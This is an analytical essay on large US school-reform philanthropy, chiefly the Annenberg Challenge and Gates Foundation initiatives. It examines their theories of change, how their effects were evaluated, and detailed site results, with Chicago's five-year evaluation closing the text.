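# Failed Education Philanthropy and Its Lessons for Funders Who Design Research Fields

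## How foundations design reforms and how the results are judged

Education philanthropy is private giving to schools and to the people who try to improve them. Between 1993 and 2016, two American donors paid for three large attempts to reform the country's public schools, each time with expert advice. Most of the work did not raise student achievement. Funders who plan a research field, such as AI safety, face many of the same decisions.

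The Annenberg Challenge began in December 1993, when Walter Annenberg, a retired publisher, pledged $500 million to public education. Local coalitions designed the projects and raised matching money. According to the Annenberg Foundation's *The Annenberg Challenge* (2002), total spending came to $1.1 billion at 18 sites. As most of the projects were ending, *Annenberg Challenge Yields Lessons for Those Hoping to Change Schools* (Hendrie, 2002) reported that insiders and observers shared the view that the record was "at best a mixed bag".

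From about 2000, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation granted over $2 billion to improve high schools. Its main idea was to make them small. Gates (2009) conceded in *2009 Annual Letter from Bill Gates* that many of the small schools had not improved achievement "in any significant way", though later evidence from New York City changed part of that conclusion.

The same foundation's Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching ran from 2009 to 2016 in three school districts and four charter school networks. The sites agreed to rate their teachers and use the ratings in hiring, training, pay and dismissal. Spending reached $597 million, of which the foundation gave $237 million. Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) evaluated the initiative for the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research. In *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated*,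 they concluded that it had missed its goals for achievement and graduation.

### A small donor in a large system

Some 13,000 local districts, rather than a national ministry, run American schools, most of them under an elected board that hires a superintendent. New York City's district had 1.1 million students in the Annenberg years. The states write the laws that govern districts, set the tests and license the teachers. The federal government pays a smaller share of the cost than states and districts do, but has attached conditions to its money, notably through No Child Left Behind under President Bush and Race to the Top under President Obama. In most big cities a union bargains with the district over teachers' pay and dismissal rules, so a reform that changes either usually needs a new contract. Charter schools are partly outside this system because private boards run them with public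 money, and most have no union.

A foundation has no authority over any of these bodies and has little money compared with them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Public School Spending Per Pupil Reaches Historic High in 2024* (2026) reports that schools spent an average of $17,619 per pupil in fiscal 2024, with Idaho at $11,060 and New York at $31,918. At that average, spending on roughly 47 million pupils totals more than $800 billion a year. *Educational Reforms Still Have No Answer for School System* (Schneider and Menefee-Libey, 2018) puts philanthropic funding for school reform at about $4 billion a year. The figures come from different years, but philanthropic funding is clearly well under one percent of school spending.

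Single grants also amount to little per student. Hendrie reported that Annenberg's $53 million in Los Angeles had to reach 200,000 students in 247 schools. Over five years, that is $53 per student per year, before matching money. A donor on this scale cannot simply buy better schools, so it needs some reason to think that a small sum will change a much larger system.

### Theories of change

A funder's theory of change is its account of how its money will lead, step by step, to the result it wants. Candid's *What is a "Theory of Change"?* traces the term to the early 1990s and to foundations' broad programmes for poor neighbourhoods. Grantmakers have since used it for anything from a detailed map of the steps to a general storyline.

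In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Weiss listed the assumptions she found in the planning documents of those neighbourhood programmes. The first was that limited funds can make an impact. The programmes had around half a million dollars per community per year, far less than the government's War on Poverty had spent. Their designers seemed to expect that this money would persuade public agencies to coordinate their services, or that a board of prominent local people would have enough influence to make them do it.

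She also showed that even a modest programme depends on a long chain of assumptions. For job training for disadvantaged young people, she counted fifteen between the offer of training and a steady job. For example, young people have to hear of the course, sign up and keep coming, trainers have to teach well, jobs have to exist in the trades they teach, and employers have to hire the trainees. Weiss wrote that, in the best cases, such programmes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. The length of the chain may explain why the gains are so small. If, hypothetically, each step held for nine trainees in ten, independently of the other steps, only about one trainee in five would complete all fifteen.

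For school reform a chain of four links is enough to work with:

1. **Grant.** The money reaches people who can change a school, in an amount that matters.
2. **Changed practice.** Those people do something differently.
3. **Better teaching.** The new practice improves lessons.
4. **Higher achievement.** Students learn more, and the tests register it.

The small high schools were based on this kind of theory. Jim Shelton, a programme director at the Gates Foundation, told Rethinking Schools in *The Gates Foundation and Small Schools* that size was only "an enabler". He said that adults and students in a small school get to know each other, which makes good instruction easier to deliver.

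A reform can fail at any step between the grant and what children learn. In Los Angeles, a board member of the local Annenberg project thought it had spread itself too thin, which is a failure at the grant stage. Federal School Improvement Grants, a government programme for low-performing schools, failed to change practice much. The Social Innovation Research Center, summarising an evaluation by the research firm Mathematica, noted that schools with the grants used an average of 22.8 of 35 recommended practices and comparison schools used 20.3, a gap that chance could explain. With so small a difference in practice, there was little reason to expect test scores to change. In the Intensive Partnerships, the sites did change how they rated teachers, but the evaluators found little evidence that teaching improved. Even better teaching may not raise results, because lessons are only one influence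 on what children learn. Schneider and Menefee-Libey argue that reformers have mostly not addressed the stronger influences, poverty and inequality outside school.

When scores stay flat, either people carried out the plan and it did not work, which is a failure of theory, or they did not carry it out, which is a failure of implementation. The distinction goes back at least to Suchman (1969), in *Evaluating Educational Programs*, who drew it as a diagram of the programme, the intermediate process it is meant to change, and the intended effect. Using the example of an obesity clinic, he separated the question of whether attending the clinic makes people lose weight from the question of whether losing weight prevents heart disease.

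Suchman counted any failure to change the intermediate outcome, such as weight, as "program failure", even if every patient attended. A later textbook chapter, *The Essence of Program Theory*, separates more kinds of failure, using an imaginary scheme that gives people seven apples a week to improve their health. If the apples never arrive, implementation has failed. If they arrive but people don't eat them, the scheme has failed to engage anyone. If people eat them but their vitamin C does not rise, the theory is wrong at an early link. If their vitamin C rises but they are no healthier, it is wrong at a late link. The chapter also includes the case where people get healthier with no rise in vitamin C, which means the scheme worked for a reason its designers had not thought of. These distinctions are more useful to a funder because each kind of failure calls for a different repair.

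An evaluator who measures only the apples and the health, or only the grant and the test scores, cannot tell these cases apart. Chen, a theorist of evaluation, adds that a disappointing result may also mean that the dose was too weak or the measurement too crude to detect the effect. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018), the full evaluation of the Intensive Partnerships, left the cause uncertain. It lists incomplete implementation, changes in state policy, too little time and "a flawed theory of action" as possible causes, alone or in combination.

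The two kinds of failure also overlap. If a plan requires principals to spend more hours in classrooms than they have available, and they skip the visits, they have not carried out the plan, but the plan also rests on a poor theory of how schools run. Weiss's list handles this overlap better than Suchman's diagram because it includes the trainees' regular attendance among its assumptions. It is probably a mistake to expect a single cause. Birckmayer and Weiss reviewed six evaluations that had traced a programme's theory and found none in which the original theory was completely right.

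### Who decides

Critics often describe foundation-led reform as top-down, meaning that the funder and its advisers, rather than the people who carry out the programme, choose the goals and methods. Inside Philanthropy's *It's One of the Biggest Failures Yet in K-12 Philanthropy* attributes some of the criticism of the Gates Foundation to its "perceived top-down approach". The label combines three choices that a funder can keep or delegate separately: the goal, the method, and who does the work.

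| Programme | Goal | Method | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Challenge | The foundation set broad aims | Local groups chose, within a shared credo | Mostly new or existing non-profits outside the school system |
| Small high schools | The foundation wanted more graduates ready for college | The foundation chose small size; schools settled much of the rest | Schools, districts and non-profits with grants |
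| Intensive Partnerships | The foundation set it | The foundation drew the outline; sites built their own rating systems | Three districts and four charter networks |

The Annenberg Challenge fits the label worst. The UChicago Consortium, a research group that studied the Chicago project, describes the project's philosophy as "democratic localism". But local leaders had to accept a credo that included beliefs about method, namely that children learn more in small schools and that schools work better in networks. In the Intensive Partnerships, the foundation kept much more control, but each site still set its own threshold for rating a teacher effective, and almost every teacher met it.

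Grants to the urban Annenberg projects went mainly through intermediary organisations, which are non-profits outside the school system that receive grants and work with schools. A foundation that uses one delegates the work, and perhaps the method, to that organisation rather than to the district.

Funders also differ in how they find projects. Active funders define a project and look for people to do it, while responsive funders choose among what applicants propose. A request for proposals, a public call for applications on subjects the funder has specified, falls in between because the funder sets the goal and applicants compete with their own plans for meeting it. One programme can mix the styles. Annenberg's advisers practised active grantmaking when they recruited civic teams in chosen cities. Although nobody invited the San Francisco Bay Area, educators there lined up $25 million from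 the Hewlett family and its foundation, proposed their own plan and received a grant.

Active grantmaking on a large enough scale can produce a designed field, in which funders choose many of the research problems, methods and institutions in advance.

Letting grantees choose their own methods makes it harder to judge later whether the programme worked. The Annenberg sites did such different things that no single test could cover them. Tom Vander Ark, who then ran the Gates Foundation's education work, told Hendrie that the foundation had picked "a much narrower focus" for its small schools partly so that it could evaluate its grants better.

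### Estimating an effect

Test scores change from year to year for reasons unrelated to any grant. To credit a programme with a change, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it, usually from a comparison group of similar schools or students outside the programme. In these invented figures, the programme schools start out behind, as poor urban schools usually do.

| Average score | Before | After | Change |
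|---|---|---|---|
| Programme schools | 300 | 312 | +12 |
| Comparison schools | 310 | 318 | +8 |

Someone who looks only at the programme schools sees a gain of 12 points. Someone who compares the two groups at the end sees the programme schools 6 points behind and may decide that the money did harm. The method of difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

(312 − 300) − (318 − 310) = 12 − 8 = 4 points.

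This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme, which nobody can observe. Evaluators look for evidence in earlier years, because the assumption is more plausible if the two groups moved in parallel before the grant.

The comparison group can also receive something like the treatment. If a new state law pushes the comparison schools into a similar reform that accounts for 3 of their 8 points, the programme's full effect is 7 points, but the calculation still gives 4. Stecher and colleagues had this problem because three of the four states in their study introduced their own teacher-evaluation mandates during the initiative. Their estimates therefore measure only what the initiative added to the state reforms.

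Gutierrez, Weinberger and Engberg (2016) checked their results with a second method, synthetic control, in *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*, an interim report on the same initiative. They combined other districts in the state into a weighted average that resembled the programme district before the grant. They then did the same for districts that had never had the programme, to see how large an apparent effect could arise without it. They could not find a good match for Memphis because its students differed too much from those in other Tennessee districts.

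A lottery study avoids most of this. When a school has more applicants than places and draws names, winners and losers differ only by luck, so a later gap between the two groups is the effect of winning. But the result covers only students who applied, and only schools popular enough to need a lottery, which rarely include the worst schools.

Tests use different scales, so evaluators report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. On a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of students score within one SD of the average. If the SD in the example is 40 points, the 4-point effect is 0.10 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Gutierrez and colleagues estimate that students in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) typically gain about half an SD a year in mathematics and a third of an SD in reading, so 0.10 SD is about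 a fifth of a year's progress in mathematics. Project STAR, Tennessee's experiment with small classes in the first years of school, produced effects of 0.19 to 0.28 SD, which are large for this field.

Every estimate has a margin of error, and "no significant effect" means only that the margin includes zero. An estimate of 0.04 SD with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.14 is compatible with slight harm and with a gain of more than a quarter of a year's learning in mathematics. An interval from −0.01 to 0.02 is not significant either, but it rules out any effect large enough to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Newspaper summaries tend to report both results as "it didn't work". In the interim figures for Memphis, the mathematics estimate for 2013–14 was −0.18 SD, a loss of over a third of a year's learning, but it was not statistically significant.

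The margins of error are so wide because the programme covered whole districts. A district may have 100,000 students, but it has one superintendent and one budget, and a bad year for either can affect results in every school at once. The evaluator has to allow for such shocks, and with only three districts and four charter networks in the programme, testing more students does little to narrow the margins.

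## The Annenberg Challenge: $500 million given through local reform groups

Walter Annenberg, an 85-year-old former ambassador to Great Britain, announced his gift at the White House in December 1993, with President Clinton beside him. Domanico, Innerst and colleagues (2000), in *Can Philanthropy Fix Our Schools?*, write that he said he was motivated by rising violence among young people. He thought education was the best remedy, but said he would consider a better one if anybody had it.

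Three men advised Annenberg: Vartan Gregorian, the president of Brown University; Theodore Sizer, who led the Coalition of Essential Schools, a national network of progressive schools based at Brown; and David Kearns, a former chairman of Xerox who had become an advocate of school reform. The plan benefited their own institutions and ideas. Brown became the home of a new Annenberg Institute for School Reform, which received $50 million and housed the Challenge's national office. Local groups had to accept a credo close to the existing principles of the schools in Sizer's coalition.

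Accounts differ on how the money was split. The Annenberg Foundation says $113 million went to national reform bodies and $387 million to local projects. The national share included $50 million for the Institute, $57 million for New American Schools, which developed models for restructuring schools, and $6 million for the Education Commission of the States to spread those models. Domanico and colleagues list 18 projects with grants totalling $367.6 million and assign the other $132.4 million to national organisations.

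| Grants | $ million |
|---|---|
| Nine large urban projects | 285.6 |
| Rural Challenge | 50.0 |
| Three arts education projects | 19.5 |
| Five smaller city projects | 12.5 |
| Three national reform bodies | 113.0 |
| Not itemised | 19.4 |
| Total | 500.0 |

The two versions differ by $19.4 million, shown in the second-to-last row. The larger figure for national bodies seems to have been calculated by subtracting the project grants from $500 million. The project grants that the foundation describes individually also total about $367.6 million, so neither source itemises the disputed money. It may have gone to the national office or to later grants, but that is a guess.

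### What the donor kept and what it gave away

The foundation chose what kind of organisation would run each project and set the financial terms, but it left most educational decisions to the local groups.

| The foundation decided | Local groups decided |
|---|---|
| Which cities to approach, except the Bay Area | Which schools to work with, and how many |
| That an intermediary organisation would run the project | Who would lead it |
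| The credo about good schools | The plan for improving them |
| How much matching money each site had to raise | Which donors to ask |
| That 90 percent of the grant must reach schools | What to spend it on |
| That every site must pay for an evaluation | Which researchers to hire |

The intermediaries were supposed to bring in university presidents, business leaders and publishers who had stayed out of school reform. They also kept the grants from being absorbed into district budgets. The Challenge's leaders saw this as an alternative to the two reforms then popular, private-school vouchers and tighter central control. The approach was weak because the intermediaries had no authority over anyone. Charles Kerchner, who studied the Los Angeles project, observed that it could not hire or fire a principal or "strike terror into the heart of a superintendent".

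Los Angeles had to match its grant dollar for dollar, the Bay Area three to one and the other big urban sites two to one. No more than half the match could come from public funds. The sites raised over $600 million, but not all of it was new charitable money. In Philadelphia, companies and foundations told museums and small charities they had long supported that the match had used up their giving budgets. The 120-year-old Citizens Committee for Public Education closed in early 1999, partly for this reason. Its director told Innerst that bank mergers and an unhelpful board had also hurt it.

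The 10 percent limit on overhead kept the project offices small, but once the sites had chosen their schools, they found that overworked teachers expected the project staff to advise and coach them and help analyse their test data. Most sites also chose to reach many schools rather than concentrate on a few. A school in Los Angeles typically got $20,000 to $30,000 a year. In New York, the annual grant of $5 million was about the budget of one small school, in a system of 1,100.

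Sites had to study changes in student outcomes, teaching, school climate and relations with the district and community, but the foundation set no target for student achievement. The Challenge recommended a "theory of action" evaluation, which compares a project's stated aims, the aims implied by its design and what it actually does. This helps people improve a programme while it is running, but is less useful for judging afterwards whether students learned more.

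### New York: small schools, most of them already open

In New York, Sizer asked Deborah Meier, whose small public schools in East Harlem had influenced his coalition, to put together a project. The foundation did not hold a competition. Meier needed matching money and the approval of the mayor and the schools chancellor, so she brought in groups that could get them. The Center for Educational Innovation belonged to a conservative think tank with ties to the new mayor, Rudolph Giuliani. New Visions for Public Schools knew the local foundations. ACORN, a left-wing community group, also joined.

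Domanico, a former director of the Center for Educational Innovation, wrote the New York chapter of the critique. In his account, the four partners agreed on little besides small schools. They divided the $25 million according to how many small schools each could bring, and one staff member said a list of a hundred schools "appeared overnight". Most of those schools had opened before the grant, and only New Visions made a clear effort to start more.

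The partners also wanted to change the system around the schools. They proposed a "Learning Zone", a separate district without geographical boundaries in which small schools would govern themselves through networks. One chancellor discussed it with them but left after less than two years. His successor did not want schools outside his control, and the partners were too divided to press him. Meanwhile, the state gave the chancellor more power over local districts, made the graduation exams much harder and passed a charter school law. Domanico found no connection between the Annenberg project and any of these changes, though he credits the partners with winning official recognition and written rules for small schools.

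New York University's final evaluation covered about 140 schools with 50,000 students. *N.Y.C. Students at Annenberg Sites Were 'Well Served,' Report Finds* (Hendrie, 2002) reports that reading scores in the elementary and middle schools started well below the city average and ended above it five years later. Math scores also rose but finished slightly below average. The schools had lower dropout rates and better attendance than the city as a whole. They achieved these results with less experienced teachers. In 1999–2000, 61 percent of their high school teachers were certified, compared with 82 percent citywide.

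The city average is a rough comparison. The project's schools had about the same proportion of poor students as the city and more black and Hispanic students, but fewer students who were still learning English or needed special education. In the first two years, 4 to 5 percent of their students were in special education, compared with more than 11 percent in the city. Most of the schools were also ones that families had chosen. The rise in reading relative to the city still deserves some weight, unless the mix of students changed over the five years.

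The advantage also seems to have been limited to younger children. In 1998–99, according to Domanico and colleagues, 41 percent of fourth-graders in 30 of the project's schools passed the state reading test, compared with 33 percent citywide. Among eighth-graders the figures were 34 and 35 percent, and the four-year graduation rates were 49 and 50 percent. The lottery studies of New York's small high schools cover schools that opened later.

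### Philadelphia: everything at once

Philadelphia's project came closest to being top-down, though the superintendent was in charge rather than the donor. Superintendent David Hornbeck arrived in August 1994 with a ten-point plan called Children Achieving, based on reforms he had helped design in Kentucky. Annenberg gave $50 million and the city raised another $100 million. A business group managed the grant, but a small core of district officials and outside partners designed and led the reform, according to *The Limits and Contradictions of Systemic Reform* (Corcoran and Christman, 2002).

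The plan covered all 257 schools. It introduced academic standards and gave each school a performance score, with rewards and penalties attached. It also divided the district into 22 clusters and every school into small learning communities. Hornbeck wanted every student to be proficient in reading, mathematics and science by 2008, and he insisted on starting all the reforms at the same time.

He expected teachers to find good methods themselves if they had clear standards, strong incentives and freedom from the central office. The district therefore told them what students should know but gave them no curriculum. Teachers kept asking for one. The district gave them sample lessons and units in 1998, but the central office didn't start work on a common curriculum until the fifth year. For elementary reading, however, the district supplied a method, materials and training.

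Across the three subjects, the share of students who reached at least the "basic" level rose from 29.9 percent in 1996 to 41.9 percent in 1999. Corcoran and Christman found that elementary schools made real progress in reading but less in mathematics. Middle schools improved for three years and then stalled. High school scores were flat at first and rose slightly later.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from learning. Every school took part, so there was no comparison group within the district. The test was new, and scores on a new test usually rise for two or three years as teachers get used to it. Corcoran and Christman attributed most of the gains to test preparation and familiarity with the format. The state's education secretary said the first round of testing was badly run, which would make the later gains look larger. But Hornbeck pointed out that the share of students taking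 the test had grown by 22 percent, and the newcomers were probably weaker students who lowered the scores.

The reading gains have more support than the rest. Corcoran and Christman credit the literacy programme and full-day kindergarten with a major effect. *An Analysis of the Effect of Children Achieving on Student Achievement* (Tighe, Wang and Foley, 2002) also found that parts of the reform correlated with fourth-grade reading scores, but schools that carried out more of the reform may already have been better run.

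The evaluators worked for the project they were judging, and Innerst reported concern in the city that they would go easy on it. They ended up harsher than Innerst, who had called the rise in scores a modest success before their final report appeared. But their advice had little effect while it could still have helped. Corcoran and Foley write in *The Promise and Challenge of Evaluating Systemic Reform in an Urban District* that district leaders generally disregarded warnings about confusion in the schools. The leaders believed that introducing the reforms one at a time would lose the benefit of combining them.

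Hornbeck also bet that higher scores would persuade the state to give the city more money before the Annenberg grant ran out. When the state did not, he joined lawsuits against it and threatened to adopt a budget that would have closed the schools early. Business leaders who had backed him began to criticise these tactics. He resigned in 2000 over budget cuts, the programme largely ended when he left, and the state took over the district in December 2001.

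### Los Angeles: a comparison that found no effect

The founders of the Los Angeles Annenberg Metropolitan Project thought the main problem was instability. Poor children moved often, and each new school might teach and test them differently. The project therefore paid for 28 "School Families", each made up of a high school and the elementary and middle schools that fed into it. Teachers, principals and parents in a family were to agree on goals and coordinate teaching.

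*The Los Angeles Annenberg Metropolitan Project* (Herman and Baker, 2003) reports the evaluation by researchers at UCLA and the University of Southern California. The researchers compared project schools with all the other schools in the same districts, using the state's standardised test from 1997–98 to 1999–2000. Scores rose in both groups. After adjusting for student and school backgrounds, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in reading, language or mathematics, either in final scores or in growth.

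This is the best comparison among the five sites outside Chicago covered here, but it has weaknesses. The state test began in 1997–98, after two of the three groups of School Families had received their grants, so it provides no scores from before the project. Half the School Families had only about three years of funding. The teacher surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not compare the students of committed teachers with those of teachers who had barely heard of the project.

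The evaluation does indicate which steps between grant and achievement failed. The families spent their first years learning to run meetings, write plans and manage budgets. Fewer than a third of the schools consistently put more than one of the project's principles into practice. The design depended on collaboration, but only 26 percent of teachers agreed that they had time to plan together and observe each other's lessons.

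State policy changes in California made the work harder during these years. The state cut class sizes in the early grades, which forced schools to hire thousands of new teachers, many without credentials. Voters ended most bilingual teaching. The state also reduced teacher training days from eight to at most three, just as the project was relying on them. These changes may explain why staff at the project's schools had so little energy left for it, but they cannot explain why those schools and the comparison schools did equally well, since they affected both groups.

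The project's leaders conceded in January 1999 that the effect on achievement had been disappointing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *School Reform Report Mostly Disappointing* (1999). Maria Casillas, the project's president, said that she saw some promising things, "but they are very few".

### The projects that won second grants

Only three projects received a second five-year grant from Annenberg: the Bay Area School Reform Collaborative, the Boston project and the Center for Arts Education in New York.

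The Bay Area project put much of its effort into 86 "Leadership Schools", which got an extra $150 per student per year. Their teachers followed a "cycle of inquiry", in which they examined test results and classwork, looked for groups of students who were falling behind, changed something and checked again. Partner schools criticised each other's work, and each school presented its record to the public once a year. Stanford University researchers found that teachers in 75 percent of the project's schools were breaking down their results by race. The Annenberg Foundation also cites their finding that the Leadership Schools improved more than schools outside the project, even where they had more poor and minority students. The foundation doesn't say how much more, and schools willing to accept this much scrutiny may already have been improving.

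Boston had only $10 million and concentrated on literacy in 60 schools, about half the district. Coaches worked with teachers, and staff met each month for 90 minutes to review students' writing. Nine local foundations, which had each run their own school projects, agreed to coordinate their grants after the superintendent complained that teachers had too many reforms to follow. The district later adopted the approach in all its schools, and by 2002 it was spending about 4 percent of its budget on training teachers.

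Hendrie lists the Bay Area and Boston projects among those that people close to the Challenge considered promising, and places Detroit, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and South Florida among the disappointments. The Bay Area's reputation rests partly on a comparison with similar schools. Boston's success is harder to judge because its reforms reached the whole district. Boston's second grant is therefore stronger evidence of the foundation's confidence in the project than of an effect on students.

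The arts project had the clearest effect on public spending. New York City officials had cut arts teaching in the 1970s and had not restored it. When the Center for Arts Education offered the city's schools a share of $12 million, 430 applied. Within two years of seeing this demand, officials added $75 million to the school budget for music, art and dance teachers. Officials could see from the applications that many schools wanted something the city could pay for without reorganising the school system.

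### Fordham's critique and the foundation's own account

The Thomas B. Fordham Foundation, a Washington organisation that favours tougher standards and school choice, published the critique by Domanico and his colleagues in April 2000. In the afterword, Chester Finn, the foundation's president, and Marci Kanstoroom set out four theories of how schools improve. The first is that schools know what to do but lack money or freedom. The second is that they lack expertise, which outsiders can supply. The third is standards-based reform, in which a state or district sets goals, tests students, and rewards or penalises schools. The fourth is choice, in which parents who can leave put pressure on schools to improve.

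Finn and Kanstoroom argued that the Challenge was a large test of the expertise theory and that the theory failed. They thought big-city systems lacked a reason to change more than they lacked ideas, because nobody gained much if students learned more or lost much if they did not. In their view, friendly outsiders with $25 million to $50 million could not change those incentives in districts with budgets in the billions. They advised donors to work around school systems, start new schools and support competition.

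Blair (2000) reports in *Philanthropy* that critics responded by accusing Fordham of promoting its own agenda of vouchers and choice. A spokesman for the Annenberg Institute objected that the authors had looked at only three of the 18 projects, New York, Philadelphia and Chicago, and that two of those still had a year to run. The objection about timing was fair, and New York's final reading results were better than Domanico had expected. But the three cities received about a third of the project money, which makes the objection about coverage weaker.

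The larger problem is the inference that the theory was wrong because the projects changed little. Finn and Kanstoroom judged that the Challenge had carried out its strategy with reasonable competence, but their own New York chapter describes four partners who counted existing schools as part of the project and could not agree on what to ask of the chancellor. The New York project was therefore not a clean test of whether outside expertise helps. The case studies also do not show that standards or choice would have worked better. Finn and Kanstoroom suggested that standards and rewards might have produced Philadelphia's gains, but the later evaluation traced most of those gains to test preparation.

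Their point about incentives is stronger than their ranking of the theories. In both New York and Los Angeles, the people who ran the schools could take the money without changing much. The foundation had asked New York's officials to approve the project but had not asked them to commit to any change before it paid.

The foundation and the Institute published the Challenge's retrospective, *Lessons and Reflections*, in June 2002. They wrote it for the general public, and it relies more on stories from schools than on data. It concedes that the Challenge "did not work miracles" and that most big-city schools were still not doing their job. It blames rapid turnover of superintendents, changes in state policy and a lack of reliable public funding. Its view of the limits of a gift this size is close to Fordham's, but the foundation wanted more public money and more allies for the existing schools,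 while Fordham wanted to put pressure on them.

The retrospective's main positive claim is that training teachers gave the best return of anything the Challenge paid for. Both school projects that won second grants had emphasised it. But the foundation offers no estimate of how much students gained from the training. In Los Angeles, Herman and Baker report that most teachers were satisfied with their training and felt able to use it, but researchers who then visited classrooms in four School Families found that students often had no demanding work to do.

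## Chicago's Annenberg schools and their five-year evaluation

Chicago's project received $49.2 million, about as much as Philadelphia's, and researchers studied it more closely than any other Annenberg site. From autumn 1996 to summer 2001, a team at the UChicago Consortium on School Research followed the schools with grants and compared them with other schools in the city.

### Local reformers write the plan

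Three people started the bid: William Ayers, a professor of education; Anne Hallett, who ran a national campaign for urban school reform; and Warren Chapman, who made education grants at a Chicago foundation. Ayers recalled that he heard about the gift on the radio at six in the morning and that the three met for lunch that day (Shipps, Sconzert and Swyers, 1999, *The Chicago Annenberg Challenge*). Though the group was local, Hallett and Chapman were already unpaid advisers to the national Challenge.

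They put together a working group of 73 people, many of them veterans of an earlier campaign. A 1988 state law had given every Chicago school its own council that could choose the principal and control part of the budget. The working group wanted to extend this local control from governance to teaching. Mayor Richard M. Daley's office, the school system and the teachers' union all submitted rival proposals. The working group's proposal won in January 1995, with help from the heads of three local foundations who had promised matching money in advance.

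Accounts of the project often call it a $150 million programme because of the two-to-one match. Little of the match was new money. The Annenberg Foundation let Chicago count grants that local foundations were already making for school reform, as well as public money already committed to the 1988 reform. The project certified about $110 million in matching funds but handled less than $5 million of that money.

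A committee drawn mostly from the working group wrote the request for proposals and screened the first applications. Some members belonged to organisations that later received grants. Ayers, for instance, co-directed the Small Schools Workshop at the University of Illinois at Chicago, which had the largest network of schools in 1999. A separate board, chaired by Barack Obama, then a civil rights lawyer, made the awards. Its members were supposed to have no stake in the grants.

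### Time, size and isolation

The founders' theory of change began with three obstacles to good teaching. Teachers had too little time to teach well or to learn from each other. Schools and classes were too large for adults to know the children. Teachers were isolated from their colleagues, and schools were isolated from parents and the neighbourhood.

To get a grant, schools had to form a network of at least three and find an "external partner", Chicago's name for an intermediary organisation. Each network had to work on at least one of the three obstacles but could choose its own method. The project set no specific goals for individual schools and prescribed no programme (Wenzel, Smylie and colleagues, 2001, *Development of Chicago Annenberg Schools*). Its leaders hoped that other schools would copy whatever worked and that the successes would eventually influence policy for the whole system.

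Networks representing two-thirds of the city's schools sent letters of intent in the summer of 1995, and the board approved 35 networks that November. By 1999 there were 45 networks with 206 schools, about nine in ten of them elementary schools.

Over a third of the partners were universities, according to *Working for School Improvement* (Sconzert, Smylie and Wenzel, 2004). The rest were reform groups, neighbourhood associations, museums and arts organisations, including the Chicago Symphony Orchestra, which worked with three schools. One partner in three had never worked with schools on a long-term improvement project. Neighbourhood groups that knew how to organise parents now had to give advice on lessons. The founders had expected the schools in each network to do most of the work together and use the partner as a resource, but the networks struggled and the partners gradually became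 the main agents of change.

The partners themselves received little support. One programme director, who had limited experience of school improvement, was mainly responsible for helping all 45. Most partners also complained about the detailed budget and activity reports they had to write twice a year.

### Two days of help a week

The grants to networks were small, and they shrank quickly after 1999.

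| Year | Schools | Grants to networks ($ million) | Average per school ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 138 | 2.1 | 15,000 |
| 1997 | 177 | 6.8 | 38,000 |
| 1998 | 211 | 7.8 | 37,000 |
| 1999 | 206 | 9.6 | 47,000 |
| 2000 | 206 | 5.9 | 29,000 |
| 2001 | 206 | 0.5 | 2,600 |

Sconzert and colleagues calculate that the average grant in 1999 was 1.2 percent of an elementary school's operating budget, which implies a budget of about $3.9 million. Annenberg elementary schools averaged 706 pupils, so the grant came to about $21 per pupil in the first year and $67 in 1999, the highest year. The Bay Area's Leadership Schools got $150 per pupil.

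Even these averages include the partner's share. In 1999 a partner had about $160,000 for four or five schools, roughly the cost of two professional staff. If the partner spent it all on staff who divided their time evenly, each school got a little over two days a week of one person's time to help change how the whole school taught.

The schools also had a much larger source of flexible money. G. Alfred Hess, who had helped write the grant proposal, told The Chicago Reporter that the project's $10 million a year looked small beside the $300 million a year in state antipoverty funds. The state money averaged about $545,000 for each of some 550 schools, nearly twelve times the Annenberg grant at its peak. The 1988 law had given schools control of much of this money and allowed them to hire outside consultants. A school that badly wanted a partner could therefore have paid for one already, though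 the grant may have prompted some schools to look for help.

Project officials later thought that giving more money to fewer projects might have produced more concrete results. If the $9.6 million for 1999 had gone to 18 schools, each would have received about $533,000, or 14 percent of its budget. That might not have worked either, but it would have tested the idea far better.

### What the evaluators found

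The Chicago project paid for most of its own evaluation, with help from other donors. The MacArthur Foundation's *Chicago Annenberg Challenge* lists $350,000 for the evaluation in 1997 and $50,000 in 2000. The researchers used scores on the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, the standardised tests the city gave its pupils. They also surveyed teachers and students repeatedly, interviewed teachers and principals, and observed a sample of schools over several years.

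The evaluators compared the Annenberg schools with Chicago schools that had similar students but no Annenberg grant. Good matches were easier to find than in most cities because the Annenberg schools were so ordinary. Wenzel and colleagues show how closely the Annenberg elementary schools resembled those in the city as a whole in 1998–99.

| Elementary schools, 1998–99 | Annenberg | Citywide |
|---|---|---|
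| Average enrolment | 706 | 696 |
| Low-income students | 85% | 85% |
| Students in bilingual education | 18% | 18% |
| At or above national norms in reading | 35% | 36% |
| At or above national norms in mathematics | 42% | 43% |

The Annenberg schools had applied for their grants, so they may have been more ambitious than schools outside the programme. This would normally make a programme look better than it was, which makes a finding of no effect more believable. The comparison also covered about 200 schools in the programme and over 300 outside it, so a bad year at a few of them could not affect the result much.

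By 1999 the Annenberg schools had improved in several small ways. Leadership was stronger, and teachers cooperated more and used more interactive methods in reading lessons. Test scores had risen, but students were less engaged and behaved worse in class. Most of these changes, good and bad, had also happened in schools across the city. The evaluators called these findings provisional because schools might need longer to change.

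With two more years of data, Mark Smylie, Stacy Wenzel and their colleagues still found no statistically significant difference between Annenberg and other schools in how fast achievement rose. Their final report, published in August 2003, also found no such difference in classroom behaviour, students' confidence in their own abilities or their social skills. Even the Annenberg schools' ways of working had improved no more than those of other schools, so the programme seems to have failed before it could affect test scores.

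Later writers have quoted the evaluation selectively, especially after Obama ran for president in 2008. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Annenberg Challenge* correctly quotes the finding of "little evidence of an overall Annenberg school improvement effect", then adds that classroom behaviour was worse after the programme. The behaviour claim is true but misleading, because behaviour also got worse at schools without a grant.

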